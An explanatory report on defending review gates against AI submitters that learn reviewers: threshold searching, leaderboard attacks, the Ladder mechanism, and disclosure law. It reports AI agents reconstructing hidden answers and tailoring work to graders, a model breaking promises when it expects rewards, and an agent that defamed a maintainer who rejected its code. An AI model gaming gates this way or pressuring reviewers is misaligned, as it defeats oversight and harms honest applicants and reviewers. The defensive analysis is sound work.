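# Defending institutional review against AI submitters that learn the reviewer

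## What a gate is and how a submitter comes to know its reviewer

A gate is a point at which an institution approves or rejects submissions. Scientific journals run gates for manuscripts, grant agencies for research proposals, app stores for software and city permit offices for building plans. The institution that runs the gate and sets its rules is the gatekeeper. A reviewer is the person or system that judges a submission for the gatekeeper, and a submitter is whoever prepares and files it. If the submitter is an AI system, the person or organization it files for is its operator.

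Review has usually relied on submitters knowing little about their reviewers. Someone who applies once every few years reads the published requirements and tries to meet them. An AI system that files every week and records every outcome can build a reviewer model, meaning a working prediction of what a reviewer will approve, and write its submissions to fit that prediction. Those submissions may be approved without meeting the standard behind the gate.

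### A permit office with 60 reviewers

A hypothetical city permit office decides 1,000 applications a month. It employs 60 reviewers. Each application goes to whichever three are free and is approved if at least two of them vote for it. The reviewers therefore do 3,000 readings a month, an average of 50 each. One operator, a property developer, uses an AI system that files 40 of the 1,000 applications.

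Forty applications a month are only 4% of the caseload, but they bring the AI system 120 readings. Each reviewer sits on one application in twenty, so she reads about two of the system's 40. The chance that she reads none is 0.95^40, or about 13%. About 52 of the 60 reviewers have therefore read at least one of its applications by the end of the first month, and all but about one have by the end of the second. After a year, the system has received 480 decisions based on 1,440 readings, an average of 24 per reviewer. A homeowner who applies once to build a garage has three reviewers and has probably forgotten their names by the next application.

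The office's replies determine how much of this the submitter can use. If the letters name the reviewers and show how each one voted, the submitter has a workable record of 24 readings per reviewer. If each letter gives only a one-word decision, the submitter has 480 yes-or-no answers and must infer who the reviewers were and how each one voted.

The easiest thing for a submitter to learn is the rule, meaning what the gate approves in practice, which can differ from the written standard. For example, the city code may require that a site drain the water from a heavy storm, while reviewers approve any application whose drainage report includes a signed calculation and a map. All 480 decisions are evidence about the rule, whichever reviewer made them.

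The habits of particular reviewers take longer to learn. One rejects any plan without a traffic count, another never opens the soil report, and either may grow more lenient with time. The submitter gets two readings a month from each reviewer, and it can learn from them only if it can tell who did the reading. Even then, the knowledge is of limited use unless the submitter can guess who will read its next application or can write one that suits every reviewer's habits.

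A submitter can also learn when and how often the office looks behind the paperwork, for instance by visiting the site or telephoning the engineer who signed the calculation. It can learn this even when no checks occur. If the office visited one site in ten at random, 40 applications in a row would go without a visit about 1.5% of the time. A submitter that files 40 applications in a month and sees no visits can therefore be fairly confident that the office visits fewer than one site in ten.

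Gatekeepers have good reason to publish the rule, because knowing it helps honest applicants as much as dishonest ones. An honest applicant has less obvious use for knowing which reviewers skip the soil report or in which months nobody visits the site.

### The value of approval and the cost of change

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) provides the basic formal model and opens with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, so a school might want to use it to choose students. Once parents know the school does this, they can buy large numbers of books and leave them unread.

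Hardt and colleagues describe a game between "Jury", the gatekeeper, and "Contestant", the submitter. Jury first publishes a rule f that assigns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every possible set of features. Contestant, whose real features are x, sees the rule and may present different features y at a cost c(x, y). She picks the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y). Moving from −1 to +1 gains her 2, so she changes her features only if x would be rejected and she can present accepted features at a cost below 2. Jury's payoff is the probability that its verdict on the features she presents matches the correct verdict on her real features.

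In this model, the correct verdict depends on the original features, so every change counts as a distortion. That is too harsh for many gates. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) reviews later work that divides features into causal ones and proxies. A student who studies more to pass an admission threshold becomes a better candidate, but a borrower who opens extra credit cards to raise a credit score does not become more creditworthy. The same distinction separates improvement, which changes a submission so that it better meets the standard behind the gate, from gaming, which changes it so that it passes without better meeting that standard. Gaming need not involve a lie, and there was none in the example of the books in the attic.

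Suppose the permit office scores drainage in whole points from 0 to 100 and approves applications at 70. An application stands at 60, and approval is worth $10,000 to the operator. A larger drain costs $8,000 and adds 10 points. Rewriting the drainage report with fuller diagrams and phrases that reviewers like costs $500 per point and does not improve the drainage. The drain would leave the operator $2,000 ahead and the rewriting $5,000 ahead, so the operator rewrites. At $900 per point, the rewriting would cost $9,000, more than the drain, and the same operator would install the drain without any change in character.

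Hardt and colleagues prove that a gatekeeper who anticipates such behavior can get close to the best achievable accuracy if costs are "separable", meaning that each state has a price and moving between states costs the difference. For costs in general, they show that finding even an approximate solution is computationally intractable. In the drainage case, leaving the larger drain aside, the remedy is to raise the bar. At $500 a point, a submitter can profitably buy at most 19 points, so a bar of 70 lets through every application that deserves 51 or more. If the bar is raised to 89, an application that deserves 70 can still reach it, but one that deserves 69 cannot. The gate then approves the right applications again, but applicants who deserve approval may have to spend up to $9,500 on polish to get it.

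This remedy fails once polish becomes cheap. If an AI system can add a point for $10, raising an application from the bottom of the scale to the top costs $1,000, and no passing score separates good applications from bad ones. The office would have to score something that rewriting cannot change, such as the drain itself.

In the model, the submitter also knows the rule from the start. In practice, institutions often publish only part of a gate's rule. Hardt and colleagues doubted that secrecy would be a robust defense, since an outsider can often learn about a rule from its outcomes. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) describes a version of the game in which the submitter has to estimate an unpublished rule from the data available to her. The accuracy of her estimate depends on how many outcomes she has seen and kept.

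### What persistent memory changes

Persistent memory is a record of past submissions and their outcomes that an AI system keeps and uses in later submissions. It can be a set of text files that the system reads when it starts work and edits when it finishes. The underlying model need not change.

With such files, a rejection from fourteen months ago is as easy to retrieve as one from yesterday. Operators can also share a memory. Twenty small builders who each file two applications a month learn little separately, but if they all use one vendor's system with a common memory, that memory gains 40 outcomes a month, the same number as the developer's. The permit office would still see twenty unrelated applicants. Human go-betweens such as grant consultants have long done something similar, but they are expensive and eventually retire. AI also makes it easy to file often. According to an estimate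 in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, a popular open-source project used to receive two or three bug reports a week, and some now receive hundreds at once.

*FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured what an agent with memory can learn from repeated grading. It tests AI agents on financial work. A language model plays an investor who has a trading strategy in mind and reveals its details only when asked. The agent has to find its own market data, test the strategy on past prices and deliver a report with supporting files. Programs and an AI judge then grade the session on 45 dimensions. A session passes only if the investor is satisfied and the agent fails none of the 15 dimensions that act as vetoes. Four agents with memory switched off and one model without tools passed none of their 150 sessions.

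Cao and colleagues then gave one of the agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, a memory that lasted from session to session. After each session, a review step read the evaluator's report and edited the memory. The agent failed all ten tasks at the first attempt, with eight failed vetoes on the median task. It eventually passed all ten after 506 sessions in total, with a median of 34.5 per task and a range of 12 to 132. On the median task, the average number of failed vetoes fell from 6.3 in the first five sessions to 2.6 in the last five before the agent passed.

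The agent did this with restricted feedback. The evaluator returned scores without reasons for the strategy dimensions and all but one of the data dimensions, because the reasons would have exposed the hidden strategy. In six of the ten tasks, the last veto to clear was on one of these dimensions, which checked that every rule in the strategy had a single executable definition. The agent had to work out what was wrong from the investor's words and the score alone. Withholding the reasons may have slowed the agent down but did not stop it.

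These results show that the agent learned from feedback, but they are not enough to show gaming. The agent learned to deliver, among other things, a log of trades with prices and a table that specified the strategy, which looks like improvement because an investor can use them to check the returns. But Cao and colleagues warn that scores can leak information about the hidden strategy across attempts, and they recommend that leaderboard results come from agents that have stopped learning. Some of the acceptances may therefore rest on familiarity with one particular investor. The agent also stopped practicing a task once it was accepted, so the figures give little indication of how reliably it would pass again. The agents without memory had only three tries at each task, which makes it hard to separate the effect of memory from that of persistence.

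The permit office's AI submitter files 40 applications a month, more than the median FinCosmos task required. A month may still not be enough for it to learn the reviewer, because a permit decision carries much less information than 45 scores.

What an agent learns from its memory also depends on what the gate measures. The simulated investor approved 35 of the 150 sessions without memory, and all 35 failed a program check. In 29 of them, the agent had left out the trade log or the prices, so nobody could reconstruct the returns it reported. An agent that learned only from the investor's approval would have had little reason to start including them.

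### Training that favors the grader

Through memory, a system learns about a gate it has already met. Training may also give it a more general tendency to satisfy whoever grades its work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and the training process strengthens whatever behavior scored well. The model may learn to do the task, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards the right thing, the two look the same from outside.

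*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from the safety research organization Apollo Research and from OpenAI, took snapshots from several stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each snapshot further on invented articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred some feature of the output and another party, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred its opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The difference in behavior between the copies measures how far the model follows the grader. The parties' preferences must conflict because a model that learns only that graders like a certain coding style might adopt it in the belief that users like it too.

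The researchers began with matters of coding style that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Later snapshots favored the grader's preference more strongly than earlier ones did, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. In one of the honesty tests that followed, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a restricted tool, but it cannot finish the task without that tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

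The late snapshot was already close to the 87% before it saw any of the documents. Most of the change came from the other condition, in which the model became honest because it believed honesty would score well. A gatekeeper could take some comfort from that if its reviewers reward the right thing and the submitter believes they are looking.

Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and the strength of the trend varied among those. A training grader also differs from a permit reviewer, and the experiment did not test whether a model carries this inclination over to an outside institution. That seems plausible, though, and an AI submitter that did so would start reasoning about what the reviewer rewards before it had any outcomes in memory.

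### The matplotlib case

A submitter can also study the reviewer as a person. In February 2026 an AI agent did this to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. He describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software for autonomous agents, proposed a code change to make the library faster. Shambaugh closed the request because matplotlib's policy called for a human who could demonstrate an understanding of any new code. In the sequel to that post, he gives another reason: he had written up that problem as an easy first task for new programmers.

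The agent went through Shambaugh's history of contributions, searched the internet for personal information about him and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. According to Mossdorf's *WTF*, an article for the German news site heise, the agent argued in part that Shambaugh's own 25% speed improvement had been acceptable while its 36% improvement was unwelcome. In another post, the agent listed what it had learned, including "Research is weaponizable", and explained that a contributor's history can be used to highlight hypocrisy. A day after the attack, it apologized and promised to read project guidelines more carefully.

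In this case, a submitter turned a refusal into written lessons about reviewers. The incident was not gaming as defined above, because the agent left the code alone and pressured the reviewer instead. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reproduces the agent's personality file, which encouraged it to keep such notes with the lines "These files are your memory. Read them. Update them."

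It is less certain who was behind the attack. The operator came forward anonymously and said he gave the agent very little guidance and had not ordered the post or read it before it went up. Shambaugh believes him, but the claim rests on the operator's word, and the operator left the agent running for six days after the post appeared. Shambaugh argues that the answer changes little, since a person with a hundred such agents could do the same to thousands of people.

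The attack did not get the code accepted, and the maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth having. But the attack did hurt Shambaugh, who estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent. Open-source projects review code in public, so the agent had his name and his whole record of contributions from the start. A permit office that prints three reviewers' names on every decision letter gives an AI submitter at least those names.

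## Estimating how much each decision reveals

How quickly an AI submitter learns a gate depends on leakage, which is how much each decision, and any feedback sent with it, reveals about how the gate decides. A gatekeeper can estimate leakage in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. A verdict without feedback, either approved or rejected, therefore carries at most one bit, and less when the submitter expects one outcome more than the other. If the submitter is 90% sure of approval, the verdict carries 0.47 bits on average.

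A submitter can find a hidden threshold quickly even if each decision reveals only one bit. Suppose the office requires a minimum drain capacity but does not publish the figure. The submitter knows only that it lies between zero and 1,024 liters a second, because a plan with that capacity passed. It files a plan with 512. Approval means that the minimum is 512 or less, and rejection means that it is more. Each later plan tests the middle of the remaining range. Every verdict halves the range, so ten error-free verdicts narrow it to one liter a second. This procedure is called binary search, and *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) notes that it is optimal in terms of information. Few submitters need that much precision. Five verdicts narrow the range to 1/32 of its original width, and seven are enough to find the pass mark on a scale of 100 whole points.

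### Eight thresholds at the permit office

Now suppose the office applies eight criteria, including drainage, traffic, parking and fire access. Each has an undisclosed threshold, and an application must meet all eight, so a rejection could result from failing any of them. If each threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in its range, an application set at the middle of all eight ranges has a 1 in 256 chance of passing, and the decision carries about 0.04 bits of information.

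One approved application removes this difficulty. The AI submitter copies it, keeps seven criteria at the levels that passed and lowers the eighth, so any rejection must come from the eighth. At ten verdicts per criterion, the whole search takes 80 submissions, or two months at 40 a month. If the decision letter marks each criterion as passed or failed, the submitter can vary all eight at once and learn up to eight bits per reply. The search then takes ten submissions, or about a week. A letter that stated the measured and required values for every criterion would reveal all eight thresholds in one submission.

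These totals assume that each reply arrives in time to shape the next filing. With bare verdicts, the submitter can run the eight searches side by side, so it needs a reply within about six days. If the office instead decides all of a month's applications at the end of the month, the submitter has to choose all 40 levels in advance. With bare verdicts, it can then try five levels per criterion, which divides each range into six parts, and it needs four months to reach the same precision. With marks on each criterion, it can try 40 levels of every criterion at once and needs two months. Monthly decisions therefore reduce the advantage of the more detailed letter from a factor of eight to a factor of two.

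Eighty is a rough estimate for a real office. The count rises if criteria interact, for instance if generous parking excuses a weak traffic plan. It falls if the rule is partly a checklist, because the submitter can test an item with one submission, for instance by leaving the signature off a calculation to see whether reviewers insist on it.

### What reviewer noise does to the count

Reviewers make mistakes, and a verdict that may be wrong is worth less. If each yes-or-no answer is wrong with probability p, it carries at most 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). According to *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022), finding one position among n then takes about log₂ n / (1 − H(p)) questions on average, and no method can do it reliably with fewer. For 1,024 positions the numerator is 10. Applied to the permit office, the formula gives these totals:

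| Share of answers that are wrong | Bits per answer | Submissions needed, bare verdicts | Submissions needed, marks on each criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 80 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 151 | 19 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 424 | 53 |

The formula becomes exact only for very large n, so a real search would differ somewhat. At 40 applications a month, 424 submissions take almost eleven months.

A submitter that files the same application several times and goes with the majority reply will do much worse than these figures. In a better method, which *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) credits to Horstein, the submitter keeps a probability for every possible position of the threshold. It files at the point it considers equally likely to lie above or below the threshold, then updates the probabilities after each reply. A system with persistent memory can do this easily.

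The office's panel of three makes the submitter's work easier, because extra reviewers make decisions more accurate and accurate decisions are easier to learn from. If each reviewer is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time. The search takes about 150 submissions with the panel, but would take about 290 with one reviewer per application.

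Real gates can be very noisy. In 2021 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent a sample of its submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) reports that 50.6% of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. Random decisions would have produced about 78%. At those rates, one committee's verdict gave less than a tenth of a bit of information about the other's. Noise on that scale would greatly slow an AI submitter trying to learn the reviewer, but no conference would choose it as a defense, because it is just as harmful to authors who aren't trying to do so.

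Noise also hides the threshold less than the table suggests. Errors may become more frequent as a case approaches the threshold, since reviewers tend to disagree more about borderline plans than about plainly good or bad ones. If so, the early steps of a search are nearly free of noise, and most errors come in the last few. A submitter can skip those steps and file slightly above its best estimate of the threshold. The number of readings it needs to learn individual reviewers' habits is a separate calculation that depends on how the office assigns reviewers.

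### The Ladder mechanism

Some gates reply with a score, which reveals more than a verdict. Machine learning competitions are the best-studied case. The host scores every entry on examples whose correct answers are hidden and posts the scores on a public leaderboard. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. The contestant submits random guesses to a set of yes-or-no questions, keeps the entries that score above 50% and combines them by majority vote. Each of these entries was slightly lucky on the hidden examples, and the vote combines their small advantages into a larger one. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, ran this attack against 1,000 hidden examples, and the score rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions. On new examples, the combined entry would be right only half the time.

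Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder mechanism, withholds most of the scores. It works with the error rate, so lower is better:

1. The host chooses a margin, say one percentage point, and starts with no best score.
2. When an entry arrives, the host computes its error rate on the hidden examples without publishing it.
3. If the new rate beats the best so far by more than the margin, the host rounds it to the nearest multiple of the margin, publishes it and records it as the new best.
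4. Otherwise the host publishes the old best score again.

A contestant whose best error rate is 30% sees "30%" whether her next entry scores 29.6% or 45%, and cannot tell a small gain from a bad mistake. With a margin of one point, the best score can improve only about 100 times, so nearly all replies in a long series repeat the previous score. The random-guess attack fails because each lucky entry lowers the error rate that the next one must beat.

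Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's published score stays within O((log k / n)^(1/3)) of the true error rate of the best entry so far, where k is the number of submissions, n is the number of hidden examples, and O means "up to a constant factor". On an ordinary leaderboard, this gap can grow with the square root of k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √k by ten but raises the Ladder's bound by only 26%. To halve the bound, the host needs eight times as many hidden examples.

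The guarantee assumes one account per contestant. A new account has no best score to beat, so its first entry always earns a published result. Zheng shows that with M accounts the bound becomes O((M log k / n)^(1/3)). The bound grows with the cube root of M, so eight accounts double it, but it grows much more slowly with k, the number of submissions. If a contestant opens a new account for every submission, the leaderboard offers no more protection than an ordinary one. Even publishing exact rankings without scores is unsafe, because an attacker with two accounts can change one answer at a time, alternate between the accounts and see from their order whether each change helped.

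The twenty small builders who share one vendor's system are separate businesses and break no rule, but they are in effect twenty accounts with one memory and would raise the bound by a factor of 2.7. Blum and Hardt offer a stricter version that keeps one running best for each place on the leaderboard instead of one per contestant, and it does not depend on knowing who is behind an account.

The Ladder also performs poorly when the hidden set is small. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, simulated a contest with 120 samples and 1,000 candidate predictors unrelated to the outcome. Their attacker submitted the predictors one at a time, noted which one had caused the last improvement, included it in every later entry and started again. After ten rounds the public error was about 0.4, whereas an accurate measurement would have given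 about 1. They propose publishing an average over random resamples of the hidden data, which makes it harder to see which change helped. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) also adds randomness and proves a better worst-case error bound, O(1/n^0.4).

Withholding scores would hurt honest contestants if they needed the scores to improve. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this with AI agents that developed machine learning models on eight datasets. In one condition, the agents saw full scores. In the other, they learned only whether each new model beat their best so far, which is one bit. The agents with one-bit feedback did as well or better. The restriction also kept measured accuracy close to true accuracy. With 5,000 hidden examples and at most 50 submissions, the two were within 2.4 percentage points of each other for the first model to set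 a new best, and within 4.7 for the seventh, at 95% confidence. However, these agents had plenty of training data on which to check their own work. A homeowner who cannot test a drainage plan before filing it needs detailed feedback more.

The proofs do not carry over to a permit office, because it has no set of hidden examples, but the office could still use the rule. An office that scores revised plans might send a new score only when a revision gains at least five points, and otherwise repeat the old one. It would have to track the best score so far for each project or vendor, since otherwise an operator could start afresh by refiling the same plan under another company's name.

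### Answers rebuilt from error reports

*EdgeBench* (2026) shows that detailed feedback can reveal a judge's hidden answers. The benchmark, from ByteDance's Seed research group, has 134 long tasks on which AI agents work for at least 12 hours and may submit repeatedly to a hidden judge. While building it, the designers looked for ways to score well without doing the task. One task asked for predictions about the flow of fluid behind a cylinder, and the judge reported the size of the error on every case. An agent used those errors to calculate the targets. If a guess of 3.0 is off by 0.4, the answer must be 2.6 or 3.4, and one more guess shows which is correct. Over more than 400 submissions, the agent reconstructed the hidden targets and put them in a lookup table, which scored a perfect 1.000, while the best entry that modeled the physics scored 0.165.

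Other agents exploited chance. In a walking-robot task, an early version of the judge used a single random seed, so it always ran the same simulated episode. A controller tuned to that episode scored 301.5 on it but averaged about 12 over 100 other episodes. In a dungeon game, an agent made its play more erratic because only its best result counted. Its best score in 311 submissions was 1,501, and its mean was 484.

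These cases came from stress tests, and the designers revised or dropped the affected tasks. They also aggregated or reduced any feedback that could expose hidden targets, set submission budgets and imposed cooldowns between submissions. For tasks that involve chance, they judged submissions on several hidden seeds. They acknowledge that these controls do not stop every adaptive attack.

A permit office could copy most of this list. If the office tells an applicant that their runoff estimate is 12% below its own, it is disclosing a per-case error, and the applicant can calculate the office's figure. If it says only that the drainage section falls short, it is giving aggregated feedback. Experiments on giving reasons are relevant to how much honest applicants lose when feedback is limited in this way. The equivalent of hidden seeds would be testing each plan against several newly drawn storms,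 so that applicants gain nothing by designing a drain for one particular storm. Budgets and cooldowns would be limits on refiling, which some institutions already impose.

AI models can game measurements without being told to, though the agents in these stress tests may have been unusually determined. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026), models improved programs over many rounds, with detailed measurements after each attempt. About 30% of the measured gains failed to carry over to new conditions. In most of those failures, the models had tailored the program to the measured conditions, although nobody had asked them to. A few failures were harmless because the new conditions left no room for improvement.

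*EdgeBench* also helps show how much memory adds beyond extra attempts, a question the FinCosmos experiment left open. On 17 tasks, it compared one continuous 12-hour run by Claude Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour runs, with everything erased between them. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1. Repetition accounts for much of what a persistent submitter achieves, but memory improves the result further.

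### Simulated reviewers

A gatekeeper can shorten its letters, but it has less control over the record it has already published. If the city posts every application with its outcome, an AI submitter can study 1,000 verdicts a month instead of its own 40, without filing anything. With enough of these records, it can train a simulated reviewer and test drafts against it in private. The office sees only the draft that passed, so a cap on submissions won't limit this testing and a search for suspicious filings won't detect it.

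The evidence comes from scientific conferences that publish their reviews and decisions on a website called OpenReview. Jung, Pyeon and Heo (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, used those records to study which factors besides novelty go with acceptance. Prompt and substantive replies to reviewers mattered a great deal, and clearer writing, balanced figures and early submission also helped. They turned the results into guidelines for authors. Much of this advice would improve a paper, though submitting early would not.

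*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes an Automated Reviewer built to judge papers written by the team's AI research system. The reviewer uses an OpenAI model, o4-mini, to write five reviews of a paper, then combines them into one decision. The team compared its decisions with the real ones at ICLR, another major machine learning conference. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected ones, was 69%. Human reviewers scored 66% in the NeurIPS experiment with two committees. Yamada and colleagues caution that the comparison "is not exact" because the two figures come from different pools of papers. On papers that o4-mini could not have seen because they came out after its training data ended, the Automated Reviewer also scored 66%.

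The average doesn't show a difference that matters for rehearsal. The Automated Reviewer accepted 45% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while the human committees accepted only 17% of the papers that their counterparts had rejected. ICLR had accepted about 35% of the papers in the Automated Reviewer's main test set, and the share works out at about 50% among the papers that the Automated Reviewer approved. An author who submitted only approved papers would therefore do noticeably better but still fail about half the time. The gain might be smaller for an author who kept rewriting a paper until it passed, because some of the rewriting would exploit the Automated Reviewer's mistakes.

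Newer systems simulate the argument between reviewers and authors as well as the verdict. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) describes two agents trained on 184,857 exchanges between reviewers and authors from OpenReview. InternReviewer writes the review, InternAdvocate writes a point-by-point rebuttal, and both can search the literature for support. Su and colleagues left the final ratings out of the training data because reviewers often change their minds during the discussion. The agents therefore learn what reviewers object to and how authors answer, but not directly what gets a paper accepted.

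A smaller record can be enough to train a simulated reviewer. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 4,011 submissions to ICLR 2025 for training and validation, and 1,000 papers from the following year for testing. The permit office decides 4,011 applications in about four months, but the developer's AI system would need more than eight years to collect that many outcomes of its own.

Recent evidence conflicts on how good AI reviewers are. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) found AI reviews better on every measure it tried, even against human reviews that editors and authors had picked out as excellent. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) asked four models to review 200 articles that leading journals had already published. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of the 800 reviews, but the rate ranged from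 17.5% to 100% depending on the model. When Hamroun planted one serious flaw in each manuscript, the models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of these flaws.

King and Worthington assessed the quality of the criticism, while Hamroun's figures show that a general-purpose model can be a poor guide to what a particular journal will accept. To game a gate, a submitter has to predict its decisions, which requires the gate's own records. A general-purpose model can still provide useful criticism, and a submitter that uses it to repair real faults before filing is improving its submission.

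## Finding out what the law requires the gate to disclose

A gatekeeper that wants to reveal less in its letters must first check what the law lets it leave out. In the United States, lenders, many health insurers and federal agencies have to give reasons when they refuse an application. Institutions in the European Union have to do the same when they let an algorithm decide about a person. These duties seldom require an institution to disclose exact thresholds. The legal grounds for secrecy mostly protect how an institution picks cases for closer inspection. Journals and code projects usually have no legal duty to explain a rejection.

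### Credit denials in the United States

Lenders have the most detailed disclosure duty. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to reasons. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets the terms in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B, which implements the act. A lender must send its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A rejection must include specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can have them if she asks within 60 days. Citing internal standards or a failing credit score does not count as giving specific reasons.

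The reasons can still be very short. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender has to name every principal factor behind a rejection but need not explain how or why it counted against the applicant. The lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. It must have actually considered or scored each factor it names. The CFPB sets no maximum but considers more than four reasons unlikely to help.

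Letters in this style would reveal much more than bare verdicts. The permit office's AI submitter needed 80 submissions to find all eight undisclosed thresholds from bare verdicts. If each rejection named every failed criterion, up to a limit of four, the submitter could vary four criteria at a time without any failure going unnamed, and finish in 20 submissions, or about two weeks. If the letters also stated the required values for those criteria, two submissions would be enough.

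Businesses with more than $1 million in annual revenue get a lender's reasons for rejecting them only if they ask in writing within 60 days. This may mean lenders have to write fewer letters to human applicants, but an AI system can send the request automatically after every rejection.

In 2022 and 2023, the CFPB issued two circulars on these notices in response to lenders' use of algorithms. As the law firm Krieg DeVault summarizes the agency's position, a lender could not excuse missing reasons by saying that its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. According to the CFPB's list of *Withdrawn Guidance*, both circulars were among 67 documents it withdrew on May 12, 2025. The National Consumer Law Center points out in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the agency did not question any of the documents' conclusions in its withdrawal notice. According to America's Credit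 Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but decided not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

The duty remains because it comes from the regulation. The CFPB revised Regulation B effective July 21, 2026, but the three major changes described in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special lending programs. The "length of residence" passage was still in the copy of the regulation that CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal rules, last checked for updates on August 24, 2026. A lender that uses a complex model therefore still has to name the factors that led to a rejection, though the CFPB no longer says what happens if it can't.

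### Federal agencies and the city permit office

The rule for federal agencies is shorter and vaguer. Section 555(e) of title 5 of the US Code, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, requires an agency that denies a written application to send prompt notice with "a brief statement of the grounds for denial." An agency could probably comply by saying that the drainage section is inadequate and explaining why in one sentence, without disclosing its own runoff estimate.

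The agency may omit the statement when the reason for the denial is obvious or when it affirms an earlier denial. The second exception could matter for persistent submitters, since an agency that denies the same application again need not explain why. An AI submitter will usually revise its application, though, and it is unclear from the text whether a revised application counts as the same one.

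Courts have enforced section 555(e) with some flexibility. In *Thomas B. Roelofs, Appellant, v. Secretary of the Air Force* (1980), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia sent a dispute over a serviceman's discharge back to the Air Force and ordered it to give reasons if it again refused him an honorable discharge. In a 2016 case, the Transportation Security Administration had refused a Venezuelan applicant permission to train at a flight school, in a notice that lacked the required explanation. According to LSD.Law's case brief, *Olivares v. Transportation Security Administration*, the court let the agency fix the defect with a later declaration but warned agencies not to count on this. The missing reasons did not win approval for either applicant. An agency that sends bare rejections therefore risks having to explain itself later, and only to applicants who can afford to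 sue.

The city permit office is not a federal agency, so section 555(e) does not apply to it. It is subject to state and local laws, which vary. Washington State law, for example, requires an agency that decides not to hold a formal proceeding on an application to tell the applicant in writing, with brief reasons and any available route of review. The permit office would have to check its own state's statutes and its city code before shortening its letters. The rules might also differ between an ordinary building permit and an exception to the zoning plan.

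### Reasons that software can read

Prior authorization is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main US public health insurance programs, adopted a rule on it called CMS-0057-F. According to the CMS fact sheet (2024), insurers covered by the rule must give a specific reason from 2026 whenever they deny a request for anything other than a drug, however the request reached them. The rule covers private Medicare plans, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program and plans on the federal insurance exchanges.

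One stated purpose of the duty is to make it easier for doctors and hospitals to resubmit. The rule therefore counts learning from a rejection as a benefit, and it is one when the first request left out a test result that the patient really had. But an AI system could also learn from the rejection letter which phrases the insurer looks for.

From January 1, 2027, the insurers must also run an API, which lets computer programs exchange data. The API must list what the insurer covers, identify the documents needed for approval, accept requests and return decisions. CMS's *Prior Authorization API*, last updated in September 2026, confirms that a denial sent through the API must include a specific reason. An AI system will then be able to read the requirements, file a request and store the reason for a denial without human help. Most of these insurers must also decide within seven calendar days,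 or 72 hours for urgent requests, so they cannot slow the submitter much by delaying replies.

The exclusion of drugs may not last. In April 2026, CMS proposed a further rule for drug requests, CMS-0062-P (CMS, 2026). *CMS proposes extension of prior authorization rule to cover drugs* (Becker's) reports that the rule would require specific reasons for drug denials from October 1, 2027. CMS still described it as a proposal in September.

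### Automated decisions in the European Union

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in Case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she should receive the scoring formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that earned each value. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores from the surrounding year so that she could check this information.

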